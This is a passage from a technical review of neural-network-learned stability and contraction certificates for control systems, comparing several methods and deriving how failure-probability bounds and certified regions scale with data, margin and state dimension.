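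Minimising this loss alone gave poor results, so Sun and colleagues added two conditions from the theory of control contraction metrics. Both concern the directions that the input cannot affect directly. The first requires gaps between trajectories in these directions to shrink through the system's own motion, and the second ensures that this shrinking does not depend on the controller's input. Both conditions constrain the metric without involving the controller, so they guide the metric's training even while the controller is still poor.

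If the inequality holds everywhere, the tracking error shrinks at rate α, apart from a possible initial overshoot. The method also limits the effect of disturbances. Let m₁ and m₂ be lower and upper limits on the eigenvalues of M, and let a disturbance of size at most ε act on the velocity. The distance between the disturbed trajectory and the undisturbed one is then at most

(R₀/√m₁) e^(−αt) + √(m₂/m₁) (ε/α)(1 − e^(−αt)),

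where R₀ is their initial distance under the metric. The first term dies out and the second approaches √(m₂/m₁) ε/α. With m₂/m₁ = 4, α = 1 and ε = 0.1, for instance, the lasting error is at most 0.2. A metric that weights some directions much more than others gives a looser bound, so the training loss also discourages such metrics.

Sun and colleagues tested their method on nine systems and compared it with others on four of them: a planar aircraft, a quadrotor, a drone landing close to the ground and a Segway. They divided each tracking error by its initial value, summed it over time and reported the 95th percentile. Their controllers scored between 0.59 and 0.77. Sum-of-squares design, reinforcement learning and model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead online, scored between 0.71 and 1.42 where they produced a result. On the three aerial systems, the learned controller took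 about 0.4 milliseconds per step, while model predictive control took between two and four seconds.

These results do not prove that the inequality behind the bounds holds everywhere. Sun and colleagues observe that all simulated trajectories could converge even when it failed at some points. They describe a grid check that could prove it everywhere, but the check relies on such conservative estimates that it usually needs a huge number of samples. They instead derive a statistical upper bound on the tracking error from simulated runs.

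### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

When a system's equations are unknown, a learned model can replace them. In *Learning Contraction Policies from Offline Data*, Rezazadeh, Kia and colleagues (2021) use recorded triples of state, input and next state to train a neural network f′ that predicts the next state. They then train a controller and a metric together, using f′ to predict how the system would behave under the new controller.

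The recordings may not contain neighbouring states to compare, so the method creates a neighbour for each recorded state by adding a small random displacement, then advances both states one step through f′. The loss is the average change in distance between the paired states, measured under the metric. A large decrease for one pair can offset an increase for another, so a negative loss does not mean that every pair moved closer.

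Contraction also does not determine where the trajectories converge. A second loss term measures the distance between the model's state and the desired state after a set number of steps, so minimising it moves the point of convergence towards the target.

Rezazadeh and colleagues prove that the true system also contracts if the model contracts by a large enough margin. They bound the model's error by the largest error on the recorded data plus the product of a Lipschitz constant of the error and the greatest distance from any state-input pair to the nearest recorded pair. The result is useful only if the recordings cover the region densely and the assumed Lipschitz constant is large enough. They suggest estimating the constant statistically from the data, which makes the guarantee depend on that estimate.

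In simulations from 256 initial states, the controller had the lowest average tracking error on both a planar car and a ten-dimensional drone. The most informative test used five drone models of decreasing accuracy:

| Prediction loss of the model | With contraction | Without the contraction term | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000057 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.16 |
| 0.000082 | 2.03 | 2.53 | 2.97 |
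| 0.000114 | 2.21 | 3.32 | 6.46 |
| 0.000158 | 2.89 | 5.39 | No stabilising controller |
| 0.000264 | 3.57 | No stabilising controller | No stabilising controller |

The entries are root-mean-square tracking errors. Contraction helped most where the model was poor, much as it did when Singh and colleagues used it to regularise quadrotor models. Contraction did not remove the effects of model error. On a double pendulum, the controller reached its target in the learned model but came to rest slightly away from it on the true system.

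### Finding larger regions

A method such as that of Chang and colleagues checks a region chosen in advance, which can limit the result. If the region is too small, it cuts off trajectories that swing out before they converge. If it is too large, most sampled states lie outside the region of attraction, where no V can satisfy the conditions. For a cart balancing a pole, the region of attraction Li and colleagues eventually found was less than 1% of the training region.

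Their two-stage method uses a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, which characterises the whole region of attraction. One function that satisfies it is

W(x) = tanh(k ∫ |φₜ(x)|² dt), with the integral running over all future time and k > 0.

The integral adds up the squared distance from the target along the trajectory. When a trajectory does not converge, the integral is infinite and W equals 1. For the cubic system without input and with k = 1, the formula gives W = x²/(2 − x²), which is 0 at the target and reaches 1 at ±1, the true boundary. An ordinary Lyapunov function does not necessarily show where this boundary is.

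In the first stage, Li and colleagues train V to approximate W while also training the controller. Computing the integral in full would require long simulations, so they simulate about 0.05 seconds and use the network's value at the end point for the rest. They draw one batch of training states from inside the current estimate of the region and another from states where V is close to 1. Periodically, they simulate trajectories from inside the estimate and extend the training region to contain those that converge.

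The second stage removes the remaining violations by using a gradient search to find states where V does not decrease, then continuing training on those states. This search takes less compute than an exhaustive solver, and *PolarNet* notes that it makes training more efficient, but a search that finds no violations does not prove that none exist.

The estimated regions were much larger than those from three earlier methods for discrete-time systems. For the cart and pole, the volume was about 330 times that of the best earlier result. For a six-dimensional quadrotor, the factor was about 150,000, equivalent to stretching the region about sevenfold in each dimension. But the evidence for these regions varies by system. Li and colleagues proved the decrease condition, outside a small set around the target, for their two-dimensional systems and for the cart and pole. For three six-dimensional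 systems, the evidence for the full regions is a strong gradient search that found no violations. For a 12-dimensional quadrotor, such searches often still found violations, and the evidence is more than a million simulated trajectories, all of which converged.

In an experiment with the cart and pole, controllers trained with only the first stage passed the trajectory test in every run, but none of their certificates passed the gradient search or the formal proof. With both stages, every run passed all three tests. Runs that trained with counterexamples but skipped the first stage, or used random sampling in place of the Zubov scheme, never passed any of the tests.

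### Controllers for changing conditions

A rocket becomes lighter as it burns fuel, so a controller designed for one mass may not suit it later. *Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) gives both the controller and V an extra argument p, a parameter that sensors measure or estimate during operation. Since V depends on p, its rate of change gains the term (∂V/∂p)·(dp/dt). This term is linear in dp/dt, so if the condition holds at the extreme values of dp/dt, it also holds at every value in between.

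Their training also has two stages. The first searches for counterexamples over all states and parameter values p of interest. The second focuses on a set where V stays below a fixed level for every p, and adds a term that enlarges this set. The controller network starts as a copy of a family of LQR controllers for different values of p, and its final layer keeps the control inputs within their limits.

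Niloy and colleagues tested a pendulum whose motor strength varied between 20% and 100%, and a quadrotor subject to three varying forces, which the controller receives as inputs. For the pendulum, the estimated region was considerably larger than the one from a sum-of-squares method. In each system, about 1% of one million states from an adversarial search violated the decrease condition. These violations mean that V is not a valid certificate for the whole set, though the 1% is not the share of all states that fail, because the search targets violations. Every simulated trajectory converged, from a million starts inside the set and another million across the wider region of interest. The simulations used only one pattern of parameter changes for each system, whereas the intended guarantee covers all permitted patterns. In the quadrotor test, however, the forces changed up to about seven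 times faster than training had allowed for.

### Building the decrease condition into the training target

Pauli and Barreau return to the smallest-input rule, but learn V and the controller together, for systems with known equations. Their controller applies a linear input −Kx and adds a correction wherever the linear input would make V decrease too slowly:

u = −Kx − [b/(|b|² + ε)] max(0, h).

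Here h is the shortfall in the required decrease. The correction follows the smallest-input rule but includes a small constant ε to prevent division by zero where b is zero. Because of ε, the correction never removes the shortfall completely.

Training compares the actual closed loop with a surrogate that is stable by design. The surrogate uses the actual velocity but, where V is not falling fast enough, subtracts just enough along ∇V to correct this. In the cubic system at x = 1.2, the velocity without input is 0.528. If the required inward speed is 0.6, the surrogate's velocity is −0.6, so the two velocities differ by 1.128. Training adjusts V, the required speed and the controller to reduce the average squared difference over sampled states. Away from the target, the network for V has no critical points, so the surrogate is well defined.

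Near the target, the correction becomes negligible compared with the linear input, so the closed loop is exponentially stable there regardless of the training result. For the loop to be stable from every starting state, the mismatch must be smaller than the required speed at all states outside that neighbourhood. Pauli and Barreau did not verify this formally, but in a grid check over the training region, the decrease condition failed only near the target.

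The tests used two systems with two states each. In the first, where a cubic term pushes the state away from the target, LQR converged from 4 of 12 starts inside the training region and 4 of 12 outside it. The learned controller converged from all 24 in each of five training runs. The smallest-input rule and Sontag's formula with a hand-derived V also converged from all 24, so the learned V was not necessary for stability here. On the second system, the Van der Pol oscillator, one version of the learned controller settled in 6 seconds but reached inputs of 8,614. Requiring slower decay far from the target lengthened the settling time to 12.6 seconds and reduced the peak input to 28.7. The method does not yet handle input limits, which would make the faster version unusable on most machines.

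The table sets out what each method needs and what it guarantees.

| Method | Data used | Must the dynamics be known? | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest-input rule | A control Lyapunov function, learned or derived | Yes, f and g | Decay at rate η wherever the rule has a solution |
| Boffi and colleagues, adaptive controller | 1,000 undisturbed trajectories | Only g and the form of the disturbance | Convergence, if V decreases at every state |
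| Chang and colleagues | Sampled states and counterexamples | Yes | Decrease throughout a region except a tiny ball, once the solver finds no violation |
| Sun and colleagues | 130,000 sampled states with reference states and inputs | Yes | Exponential tracking and a limit on the effect of disturbances, if the condition holds everywhere |
| Rezazadeh and colleagues | Recorded states, inputs and next states | No, a network learns them | Contraction of the true system, if the model error is small enough |
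| Li and colleagues | Sampled states, short simulations and counterexamples | Yes | Convergence to a small set around the target, where the proof succeeds |
| Niloy and colleagues | Sampled states and parameters, and counterexamples | Yes, and the parameters must be measurable | Nothing formal, only tests by search and simulation |
| Pauli and Barreau | Sampled states | Yes | Stability near the target, and from every start if the mismatch is small enough |

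## Theory: how fast the failure probability falls with more trajectories

For a function fixed in advance, n trajectories without a failure give a bound of 1 − β^(1/n) on the failure probability, with confidence 1 − β. The bound for a learned certificate has to be larger, by an amount that depends on how many substantially different candidates training could have produced.

### Counting the candidates

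Suppose that training chooses from a list of m functions, drawn up before the data arrive. A function whose failure probability exceeds ε passes n independent trajectories with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). The probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any such function on the list passes is at most m e^(−εn). Setting this equal to β gives

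ε = ln(m/β)/n.

With confidence 1 − β, every function on the list that passes all n trajectories has a failure probability of at most ε, regardless of how training chose among them. For a million candidates and β = 0.01, ε is 1.8% at 1,000 trajectories and 0.18% at 10,000. For a single function fixed in advance, ε would be 0.46% at 1,000 trajectories, so a million candidates only quadruple the bound.

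A neural network also comes from a finite list if the computer stores each weight in 32 bits. With k weights there are at most 2^(32k) networks, so ε = (22.2k + ln(1/β))/n. The pendulum network described earlier has about 1,200 weights, so this bound is vacuous below roughly 27,000 trajectories and reaches 1% at about 2.7 million. The bound is crude, but like the more refined results, it scales with the number of parameters divided by the number of trajectories.

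### How a margin shortens the list

Most of those 2^(32k) networks are near-copies, and a margin γ lets us count near-copies as one. Let h(ξ, V) again be the largest value of the certificate's condition along the trajectory from ξ. V fails on that trajectory if h is positive. Suppose the weight vector has norm at most B, and moving the weights by a distance d changes h by at most Ld. Before seeing any data, we can choose representative networks so that every allowed network's weights are within γ/(2L) of a representative's.

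If V satisfies the condition with margin γ on a training trajectory, its representative satisfies it there with margin at least γ/2. If V fails on a new trajectory, its representative misses the margin γ/2 on that trajectory. The counting argument therefore applies to the representatives, with "misses the margin γ/2" in place of "fails". By a standard comparison of volumes, (1 + 4BL/γ)^k representatives are enough, which gives

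ε = [k ln(1 + 4BL/γ) + ln(1/β)]/n.

The bound scales with the number of weights but depends only logarithmically on the margin. The proof needs the margin because, without it, V could pass while its representative narrowly failed.

### The general bound

Boffi and colleagues take a route that also covers families of functions with no finite number of parameters. In place of a count, it uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family can fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each of the n trajectories to get signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1, then search the family for the V whose values h(ξᵢ, V) line up best with those signs. The Rademacher complexity is the average quality of the best match, for the least favourable choice of starting states:

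Rₙ = max over ξ₁, …, ξₙ of E[ max over V of |σ₁h(ξ₁, V) + … + σₙh(ξₙ, V)| / n ].

If h took only the values 1 and −1, Rₙ would be about 0.8/√n for a family with a single member, or 0.08 for 100 trajectories. For a family that could reproduce every pattern of signs, Rₙ would be 1 however large n was, and passing on the training data would be no evidence of passing on new trajectories. For a smooth family with k parameters, Rₙ is at most of order √(k/n).

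Boffi and colleagues' main lemma holds with confidence 1 − β for every V in the family that satisfies the condition with margin γ on all n training trajectories:

err(V) ≤ K [ (ln³n/γ²) Rₙ² + 2 ln(ln(4H₀/γ)/β)/n ].

Here H₀ is the largest magnitude that h can take, and K is a fixed number. They adapted the lemma from a general result on classifiers by Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, and Zhang and colleagues later extended it to trajectories that an adversary perturbs. Inserting the estimate of Rₙ for k parameters gives the theorem that applies to neural networks:

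err(V) ≤ C [ B²(L₁ + L₂)²L₃² · k ln³n/(γ²n) + ln(ln(H₀/γ)/β)/n ].

C is another constant, and B again bounds the norm of the weight vector. L₁ and L₂ bound how quickly V and its gradient change with the weights, and L₃ bounds how quickly the condition changes with V and its gradient. The product (L₁ + L₂)L₃ plays the role of L in the argument about representatives. The family must be twice continuously differentiable, which includes the tanh networks that Boffi and colleagues trained but excludes ReLU networks.

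According to this theorem, doubling the number of weights doubles the main term, and halving the margin quadruples it. Using ten times as many trajectories reduces the term less than tenfold because of the logarithms. For example, going from 50,000 to 500,000 trajectories reduces it by a factor of 5.6.

### Why the rate is near 1/n

Sampling error usually shrinks as 1/√n, but when no failures are observed, the bound on the failure probability p can shrink at a rate near 1/n because the sampling error also gets smaller as p does. The share of failures among n trajectories typically differs from p by √(p(1 − p)/n), which is three percentage points for p = 10% and n = 100. If the observed share is zero, it differs from p by p itself, so p is unlikely to be more than a few times √(p/n). Dividing by √p and squaring shows that p is unlikely to be more than a modest multiple of 1/n.

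Srebro and colleagues extend this reasoning to infinite families. The loss that counts failures jumps from 0 to 1, which Rademacher complexity cannot handle directly. They replace it with a smooth loss that equals 1 wherever the condition fails, equals 0 wherever it holds with margin γ, and falls along half a cosine wave in between. Under a standard bound, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most 2D·Rₙ on average, where D is the steepest slope of the loss. This bound alone would give a rate of 1/√n.

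A smooth loss that cannot go below zero must be nearly flat wherever it is nearly zero. If its second derivative is at most H, its slope is at most √(4H × loss). Srebro and colleagues give a heuristic version of their proof that uses this slope in place of D. With zero training loss, the bound becomes

loss ≤ 4√(H × loss) · Rₙ, and therefore loss ≤ 16H·Rₙ².

For the ramp, H is of order 1/γ², since a narrower ramp must bend more sharply. With Rₙ² of order k/n, the result is k/(γ²n). The rigorous proof adds a factor of ln³n and a large constant.

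A loss with a sharp corner can prevent the error from falling faster than 1/√n, even when a perfect predictor exists. Srebro and colleagues construct a problem with 2n unknown signs, of which a sample of size n reveals at most half. The learner has to guess the rest, and for some choice of signs its expected absolute error is at least 1/(2√n). The number of unknowns in this example grows with the sample size, but when the number of parameters is fixed, rates close to 1/n are possible without a smooth loss, as the counting arguments also show.

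### Polynomials and kernels

Some families have more parameters than their flexibility warrants. A sum-of-squares certificate has the form V(x) = z(x)ᵀQz(x), where z(x) is a list of d monomials and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix. Q has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so the theorem for k parameters gives a rate of about d²/n. Boffi and colleagues improve this to

d ln²d · ln³n/(γ²n),

again with factors for the size of Q and of the monomials. The improvement is possible because two matrices can differ in many entries and still give almost the same V. What matters is how far their difference can stretch a single vector, and a difference spread thinly over all d² entries stretches every vector very little. Fewer representatives are then needed than the number of entries suggests.

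The logarithms offset much of the gain for problems of moderate size. With 16 state variables and all monomials of degree one or two, d is 152 and Q has 11,628 free entries, while d ln²d is about 3,800. If the other constants are equal, the sharper theorem lowers the bound by a factor of only about three.

The kernel result covers functions that average infinitely many features, V(x) = ∫ α(θ)φ(x; θ)dθ, much like a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. Such a family has no parameter count, so Boffi and colleagues limit the size of the weighting α instead. They draw a finite set of random features and show that some combination of them approximates V closely enough to keep most of the margin. They must draw the features independently of the training trajectories, because otherwise the finite family would depend on the data and the lemma would not apply.

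The number of features needed acts as an effective number of parameters. It grows in proportion to 1/γ² and at most linearly with the state dimension. The lemma contributes another factor of 1/γ², so halving the margin γ multiplies the main term by about 16, compared with four for a family with a fixed number of parameters.

### Putting numbers into the bound

If every constant in the theorem for neural networks, including the margin, is set to one and the small last term is ignored, the bound on the failure probability becomes k ln³n/n. These values are illustrative and do not describe any particular system. With k = 10,000 weights and n = 50,000 trajectories, the bound is about 250, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1. Lowering it to 1% with the same number of weights would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ trajectories.

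The network for the four-legged robot has about 23,000 weights, which raises the figure at 50,000 trajectories to about 590. Boffi and colleagues tested that certificate on separate trajectories and estimated its failure probability at around 1%.

The real constants are much larger than one. Srebro and colleagues state only that K is below 100,000, and a later paper on linear regression, *Optimistic Rates* (2021), describes the factor hidden in their bound as 200,000 ln³n. If K were 100,000, with H₀/γ = 10 and β = 0.01, the last term of the lemma, which does not depend on the network, would alone make the bound vacuous below about 1.2 million trajectories.

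Much of this excess comes from the method of proof. The table compares the theorem (with its remaining constant C set to one) to the count of representatives, for k = 10,000 and β = 0.01. The ratio BL/γ measures how much the condition can vary across the family, relative to the margin.

| BL/γ | Theorem at n = 50,000 | Representatives at n = 50,000 | Theorem, trajectories for 1% | Representatives, trajectories for 1% |
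|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.32 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 1.7 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 8.3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.0 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 15 million |

For a network of fixed size, counting representatives gives a far better bound than the general lemma, but it still requires millions of trajectories. Any bound that has to hold for every network in the family must account for all 10,000 weights, whether or not training makes real use of them. The general lemma is worth using, despite its larger constants, only for families such as the kernel functions, which have no parameters to count.

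Other error bounds can shrink far more slowly as n grows. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* covers the set of admissible states with small balls and bounds the error of the certificate's loss on each ball. For a two-jointed arm described by ten variables, that bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the 12th root of the number of samples. Halving it takes about 4,000 times as many samples, whereas halving k/n takes twice as many. The paper reports that batches of 10,000 to 100,000 samples still give non-vacuous bounds when training limits how steeply the network's output can change.

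The theorem is therefore more useful for its scaling than for the number it gives. The failure probability tends to zero as data accumulate if the same family and margin keep working, and smaller families and larger margins help. Engineers cannot use the theorem to decide how many trajectories to record. Dawson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that estimates of the data needed rested largely on intuition and experience. For convex searches, Boffi and colleagues acknowledge that bounds for random convex programs have sharper constants than theirs, and they use those bounds when they need a number.

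### Finding a certificate with a margin

Every version of the theorem assumes that training has found a V in the family that satisfies the condition with margin γ on every training trajectory. The bound does not depend on how V was found, so it is the same for a network that gradient descent reached by luck as for the solution of a convex program.

The margin is harder to secure because the condition's value tends to zero near the target. For a pendulum trajectory that starts where V is about 10, the value is about −2 × 10⁻⁶ by the end of the eight seconds, and with a margin that small, the factor 1/γ² in the theorem exceeds 10¹¹. Shortening the recordings or excluding a neighbourhood of the target, as described earlier, avoids this, but the bound then does not cover the part left out.

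The engineer can train first and then choose the margin that gives the best bound, because Srebro and colleagues' result holds for all margins at once. Covering all margins adds a small double logarithm to the last term. A larger margin reduces the complexity term, but more of the training data may fail to meet it. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes this trade-off for classifiers.

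If a fraction r of the training trajectories miss the margin, r becomes a floor that more data cannot remove from the bound. The finite list shows how this changes the rate. With confidence 1 − β, every candidate that fails on a fraction r of the training trajectories has a failure probability p that satisfies

p ≤ r + √(2p ln(m/β)/n).

For a million candidates and β = 0.01, the table sets the solution of this inequality for r = 1% beside the earlier bound, ln(m/β)/n, for candidates that never fail in training:

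| Training trajectories | Bound if none fail | Bound if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.018% | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0018% | 1.1% |

In the last column, the part of the bound above 1% eventually shrinks only as 1/√n. Srebro and colleagues' general bound has the same slow term. They also rewrite the bound as 1.01r plus a term that falls at nearly 1/n, where the slight increase in r absorbs the slow term. In either form, a certificate that fails on 1% of its training trajectories cannot get a bound below 1%. This limit matters for the networks in Boffi and colleagues' experiments, which were trained to minimise a penalty for violations, without enforcing the condition with a margin.

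### When more data leave no candidate

Each new trajectory adds constraints, which can shrink but never enlarge the set of functions that satisfy them all. If every V in the family fails on some initial states that the distribution can produce, a search may find a V that fits a small dataset, but no V may fit a larger one.

The cubic system dx/dt = −x + x³ shows this with one adjustable number. Take V(x) = x² + bx⁴ with b ≥ 0, and require decay at rate 1, without a margin. Working out dV/dt turns the requirement into

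1 − 2x² + b x²(3 − 4x²) ≥ 0.

For |x| up to 0.707, any b works. Between 0.707 and 0.866, b must be above a threshold that increases with |x|. Beyond 0.866, no b works, although trajectories that start between 0.866 and 1 still converge to zero.

Suppose the starts are uniformly distributed on [−0.9, 0.9], so 3.8% of them lie beyond ±0.866. With 20 recordings, there is a 46% chance that none starts there, in which case the search finds a b. With 100 recordings, the chance is 2%. A researcher who collected more data would probably see the method stop working, because the larger dataset would reveal a defect that was already there.

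The usual remedies are a richer family, a smaller margin or a weaker condition. The first two increase the bound, because a richer family raises k and a smaller margin raises 1/γ². If the network has to grow in proportion to the data, k/n does not fall. A weaker condition, such as a slower decay rate, leaves the bound unchanged, but the certificate then proves a weaker property.

The theory also requires the starting states to be independent draws from one distribution and every trajectory to stay in a bounded set. Dawson and colleagues point out that the second requirement limits the theory to systems already known to be stable in this sense. Finally, the theory assumes that sensors observe the full state. A function of the sensor reading cannot distinguish two states that have different velocities but produce the same reading.

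The theorem assumes exact derivatives and a check of the condition at every instant. In practice the check covers only the recorded instants, so the bound applies only to failures at those instants. A margin can absorb errors in the estimated velocity if their size has a known limit. An error of size e changes ∇V·ẋ by at most |∇V|e. Where the gradient has length 5, an error of 0.16, typical of the slightly noisy angle sensor considered earlier, can change ∇V·ẋ by up to 0.8, so the margin there must be at least 0.8 to absorb it.

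### Whether the rate can be improved

An upper bound may be loose, and only a lower bound can show how loose. Boffi and colleagues left lower bounds for learning certificates to future work, and none appears to have been published since, although sharp results exist for related problems.

Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, studied classifiers that separate two classes of points with a flat boundary. When all n training points have margin γ, the error of such a classifier is at most of order ln(γ²n)/(γ²n), apart from a confidence term. An earlier lower bound matches this up to a constant, so the factor 1/γ² is unavoidable in their problem, but two of the three logarithms in Srebro and colleagues' bound are not. Their upper bound holds in any dimension, so only the margin restricts the family of classifiers. For a certificate network with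 a fixed number of weights, however, counting representatives replaces 1/γ² with a logarithm.

The slow term that appears when some training points miss the margin is also unavoidable in these problems. Larsen and Schalburg (2025) proved an upper bound for weighted votes among simple classifiers in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*. It matches a known lower bound for nearly all sample sizes, and both bounds contain a square-root term that disappears only when no training point misses the margin.

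These lower bounds show that some classifier can pass the training data and still have the stated error, but other classifiers that pass may have a much smaller error. In the cubic example, let the starts be uniform on [−0.85, 0.85], where every b of 5.6 or more gives a certificate that never fails. Suppose training picks the smallest b that satisfies the data, just as Boffi and colleagues' convex program picks the smallest weights. The outermost recorded start then determines b, and a new trajectory fails if it starts farther out. The new start and the n recorded starts are all equally likely to be the outermost, so the average failure probability is close to 1/(n + 1), about 1% after 100 trajectories and 0.1% after 1,000.

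Suppose training requires decay at rate 1.05 on the recorded trajectories, but a failure still means a rate below 1. One recorded start beyond 0.8415 is then enough to push b above 5.6, after which the certificate never fails. The chance that 500 recordings include no such start is below 1%, and it falls exponentially as n grows. The margin must be modest, however, because no b achieves a rate of 1.11 or more for all these starts.

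The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the size of the family. *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) gives the extreme case of a convex program that chooses a point in a disc. The family of decisions it can return has infinite VC dimension, so there are arbitrarily large sets of constraints for which the decisions produce every pattern of satisfied and violated constraints. Bounds based on VC dimension give no guarantee for such a family. The program's failure probability still tends to zero as data accumulate, because the solution of a convex program with two unknowns depends on only a few of its constraints.

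## Theory: from rarely failing trajectories to a certified region

Suppose the cubic system dx/dt = −x + x³ starts from a random point between −1.01 and 1.01. The function V = x² decreases along about 99% of the trajectories, and the other 1% diverge to infinity. A 1% failure probability can therefore occur in an unstable system, but it can also occur in a stable one where V fails to decrease in a few places and the trajectories still converge. The probability measures the fraction of starting points that fail, but not where they lie or how badly they violate the condition.

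If V's rate of change varies gradually from state to state, a small region of failing starting states cannot contain a severe violation, because the surrounding states satisfy the condition. Boffi and colleagues use this smoothness to convert a bound on the failure probability into a region where V decreases at every state, apart from a ball around the target.

### A good neighbour for every start

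Let the initial states be drawn uniformly from a bounded set X of p-dimensional states. A trajectory fails if ∇V·f > −ηV at any time. (The published theorem omits the minus sign, but its proof uses it.) Suppose at most a fraction ε of X leads to failing trajectories.

The proof begins with volumes. A ball of radius r has volume v·r^p, where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the failing starts contain such a ball, its volume cannot exceed ε·vol(X), so the largest ball they can contain has radius

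r = (ε·vol(X)/v)^(1/p).

If a start ξ is farther than r from the edge of X, a ball around ξ with radius slightly larger than r must contain a start ξ′ whose whole trajectory satisfies the condition. Starts closer to the edge have no such guarantee, because part of the ball around them lies outside X. In the opening example, the failing starts all lie at the edge.

The next step is to compare the trajectories from ξ and ξ′. Boffi and colleagues assume incremental stability, which limits how far apart two trajectories can be at any time, given how far apart they started. In the simplest case, the distance never exceeds C times its initial value. The states x and x′ that the trajectories reach at the same time are then at most Cr apart.

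The last step carries the decrease condition from x′ to x. Let q = ∇V·f be the rate at which V changes, and let G_q and G_V be upper limits on the steepness of q and V. Between x′ and x, q changes by at most G_q·Cr and V by at most G_V·Cr. Since q ≤ −ηV at x′, it follows that

q(x) ≤ −ηV(x) + (G_q + ηG_V)·Cr.

The extra term stays the same size while V shrinks towards the target, so the inequality proves a decrease only where V is large enough. Suppose we accept a slower decay rate of (1 − s)η, for some s between 0 and 1. The difference sηV then has to cover the extra term. If V(x) ≥ μ|x|², this happens wherever |x| is at least

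R = √[(G_V + G_q/η)·Cr/(sμ)].

On every trajectory that starts farther than r from the edge, V decays at the reduced rate whenever the state is outside the ball of radius R. Inside the ball, the decrease condition may fail.

For example, take the cubic system with starting points uniform on [−0.5, 0.5], where neighbouring trajectories always approach each other, so C = 1. Let V = x² and η = 1, and suppose the data give a bound of ε = 1%. Then r = 0.005, G_V = 1 and G_q is about 1.09. With s = 1/2, R is about 0.14. The theorem certifies a decay rate of 0.5 for |x| between 0.145 and 0.495, which leaves out about 30% of the interval. V actually decays at a rate of at least 1.5 on the whole interval.

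### How the ball shrinks with more data

For a family with k parameters, the bound on ε falls roughly as k/n, where n is the number of trajectories. Since r is proportional to ε^(1/p) and R to the square root of r, the radius R falls as (k/n)^(1/(2p)). Halving R therefore requires 4^p times as many trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the table, X is a ball of radius 1.

| State dimension p | Radius r when ε = 1% | Share of starts farther than r from the edge | Increase in data that halves R |
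|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 81% | 16 times |
| 6 | 0.46 | 2.4% | 4,096 times |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.0001% | about 17 million times |

In 12 dimensions, a 1% failure probability gives almost no information about any particular start, because the failing starts could fill a ball two thirds as wide as X. A billion random starts would almost certainly all miss a failing region of radius 0.1, which holds only 10⁻¹² of the volume of X. Boffi and colleagues remark that an exponential dependence on the dimension p is unavoidable without further structure.

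The scaling also assumes that the steepness limits and the number of parameters stay fixed as the dataset grows. If training on more data produces a steeper V, G_V and G_q grow and R shrinks even more slowly.

The theorem does not apply to the four-legged robot, because the robot's velocities jump and so q is not smooth. Its recordings also begin with random pushes in a plane, which vary the starting state in only two of its 16 dimensions. These starting states therefore have zero volume in the full state space, and the proof depends on volume.

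### The theorem for contraction metrics

Recorded pairs test a contraction metric in only one direction at each state. Boffi and colleagues' second theorem extends the result to all directions for systems that contract under some metric, even an unknown one. It assumes that the initial state, drawn from X, and the direction of the initial gap are both uniformly distributed. If few enough of these pairs violate the condition, the system contracts under the learned metric M in all directions, at a slightly reduced rate, throughout some set of states.

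That set again leaves out starts near the edge of X. It also leaves out states that trajectories reach only after gaps of initial length 1 have shrunk below a threshold, which plays the role of R. Because these gaps still have length 1 at time zero, the theorem covers every start away from the edge if the threshold is below 1. This includes starts next to an equilibrium, so there is no hole around the target as there is for Lyapunov functions. If the threshold is above 1, the theorem may cover nothing.

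The direction of the gap adds p − 1 dimensions to the p dimensions of the starting state, so small regions of failure are harder to find. Halving the width of the excluded layer at the edge takes about 2^(2p−1) times as much data. For p = 6, that is 2,048 times as much, compared with 64 times for a Lyapunov function.

Boffi and colleagues' maps of the damped Van der Pol oscillator fit this description. They learned a metric from trajectories that started in a disc of radius 2, then used the true equations to check the contraction condition at 90,000 grid points. With more trajectories, the violations shrank and moved to the boundary of the sampled region. Testing for a lower contraction rate had the same effect. But the grid was square, and about a fifth of it lies in corners that no training trajectory can enter, because the oscillator's distance from the origin never increases.

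If the equations are known, the contraction condition can be computed in all directions at once, and the system need not be contracting to begin with. Boffi and colleagues show that M then contracts at a reduced rate from every starting point away from the edge, if ε is below a threshold. When X is a ball of radius 1, this threshold is a fixed ratio raised to the power p, so in six dimensions a ratio of 0.1 would require ε below one in a million.

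### Sampling states instead of trajectories

Incremental stability matters only after time zero. At time zero, ξ and ξ′ are at most r apart regardless of the dynamics, so smoothness is enough to extend the condition from one to the other. This suggests sampling individual states and using a Lipschitz constant of the condition to cover the states between them.

*Formal Verification of Unknown Discrete- and Continuous-Time Systems* (Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2023) does this for safety. Its barrier certificate is a function with low values where the machine starts and high values in the unsafe states. The function may rise as the machine moves, but too slowly for the machine to reach an unsafe state within a set number of steps. Rickard and colleagues compared their own method with this earlier one.

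The data are random states, each paired with the state that follows it. A convex program fits the certificate to N such pairs and maximizes the margin m. For d adjustable parameters, the theory of random convex programs guarantees, at a stated confidence, that the margin fails on at most a fraction of roughly d/N of the states. These states cannot fill a ball larger than some radius r, by the same volume argument as before. If the condition has Lipschitz constant K and m is at least Kr, the condition holds at every state.

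The volume argument gives the number of samples needed for a guarantee that allows no failures. Since r is proportional to (d/N)^(1/p), the method needs on the order of d·(K/m)^p samples. This number grows linearly with the number of parameters d but exponentially with the state dimension p.

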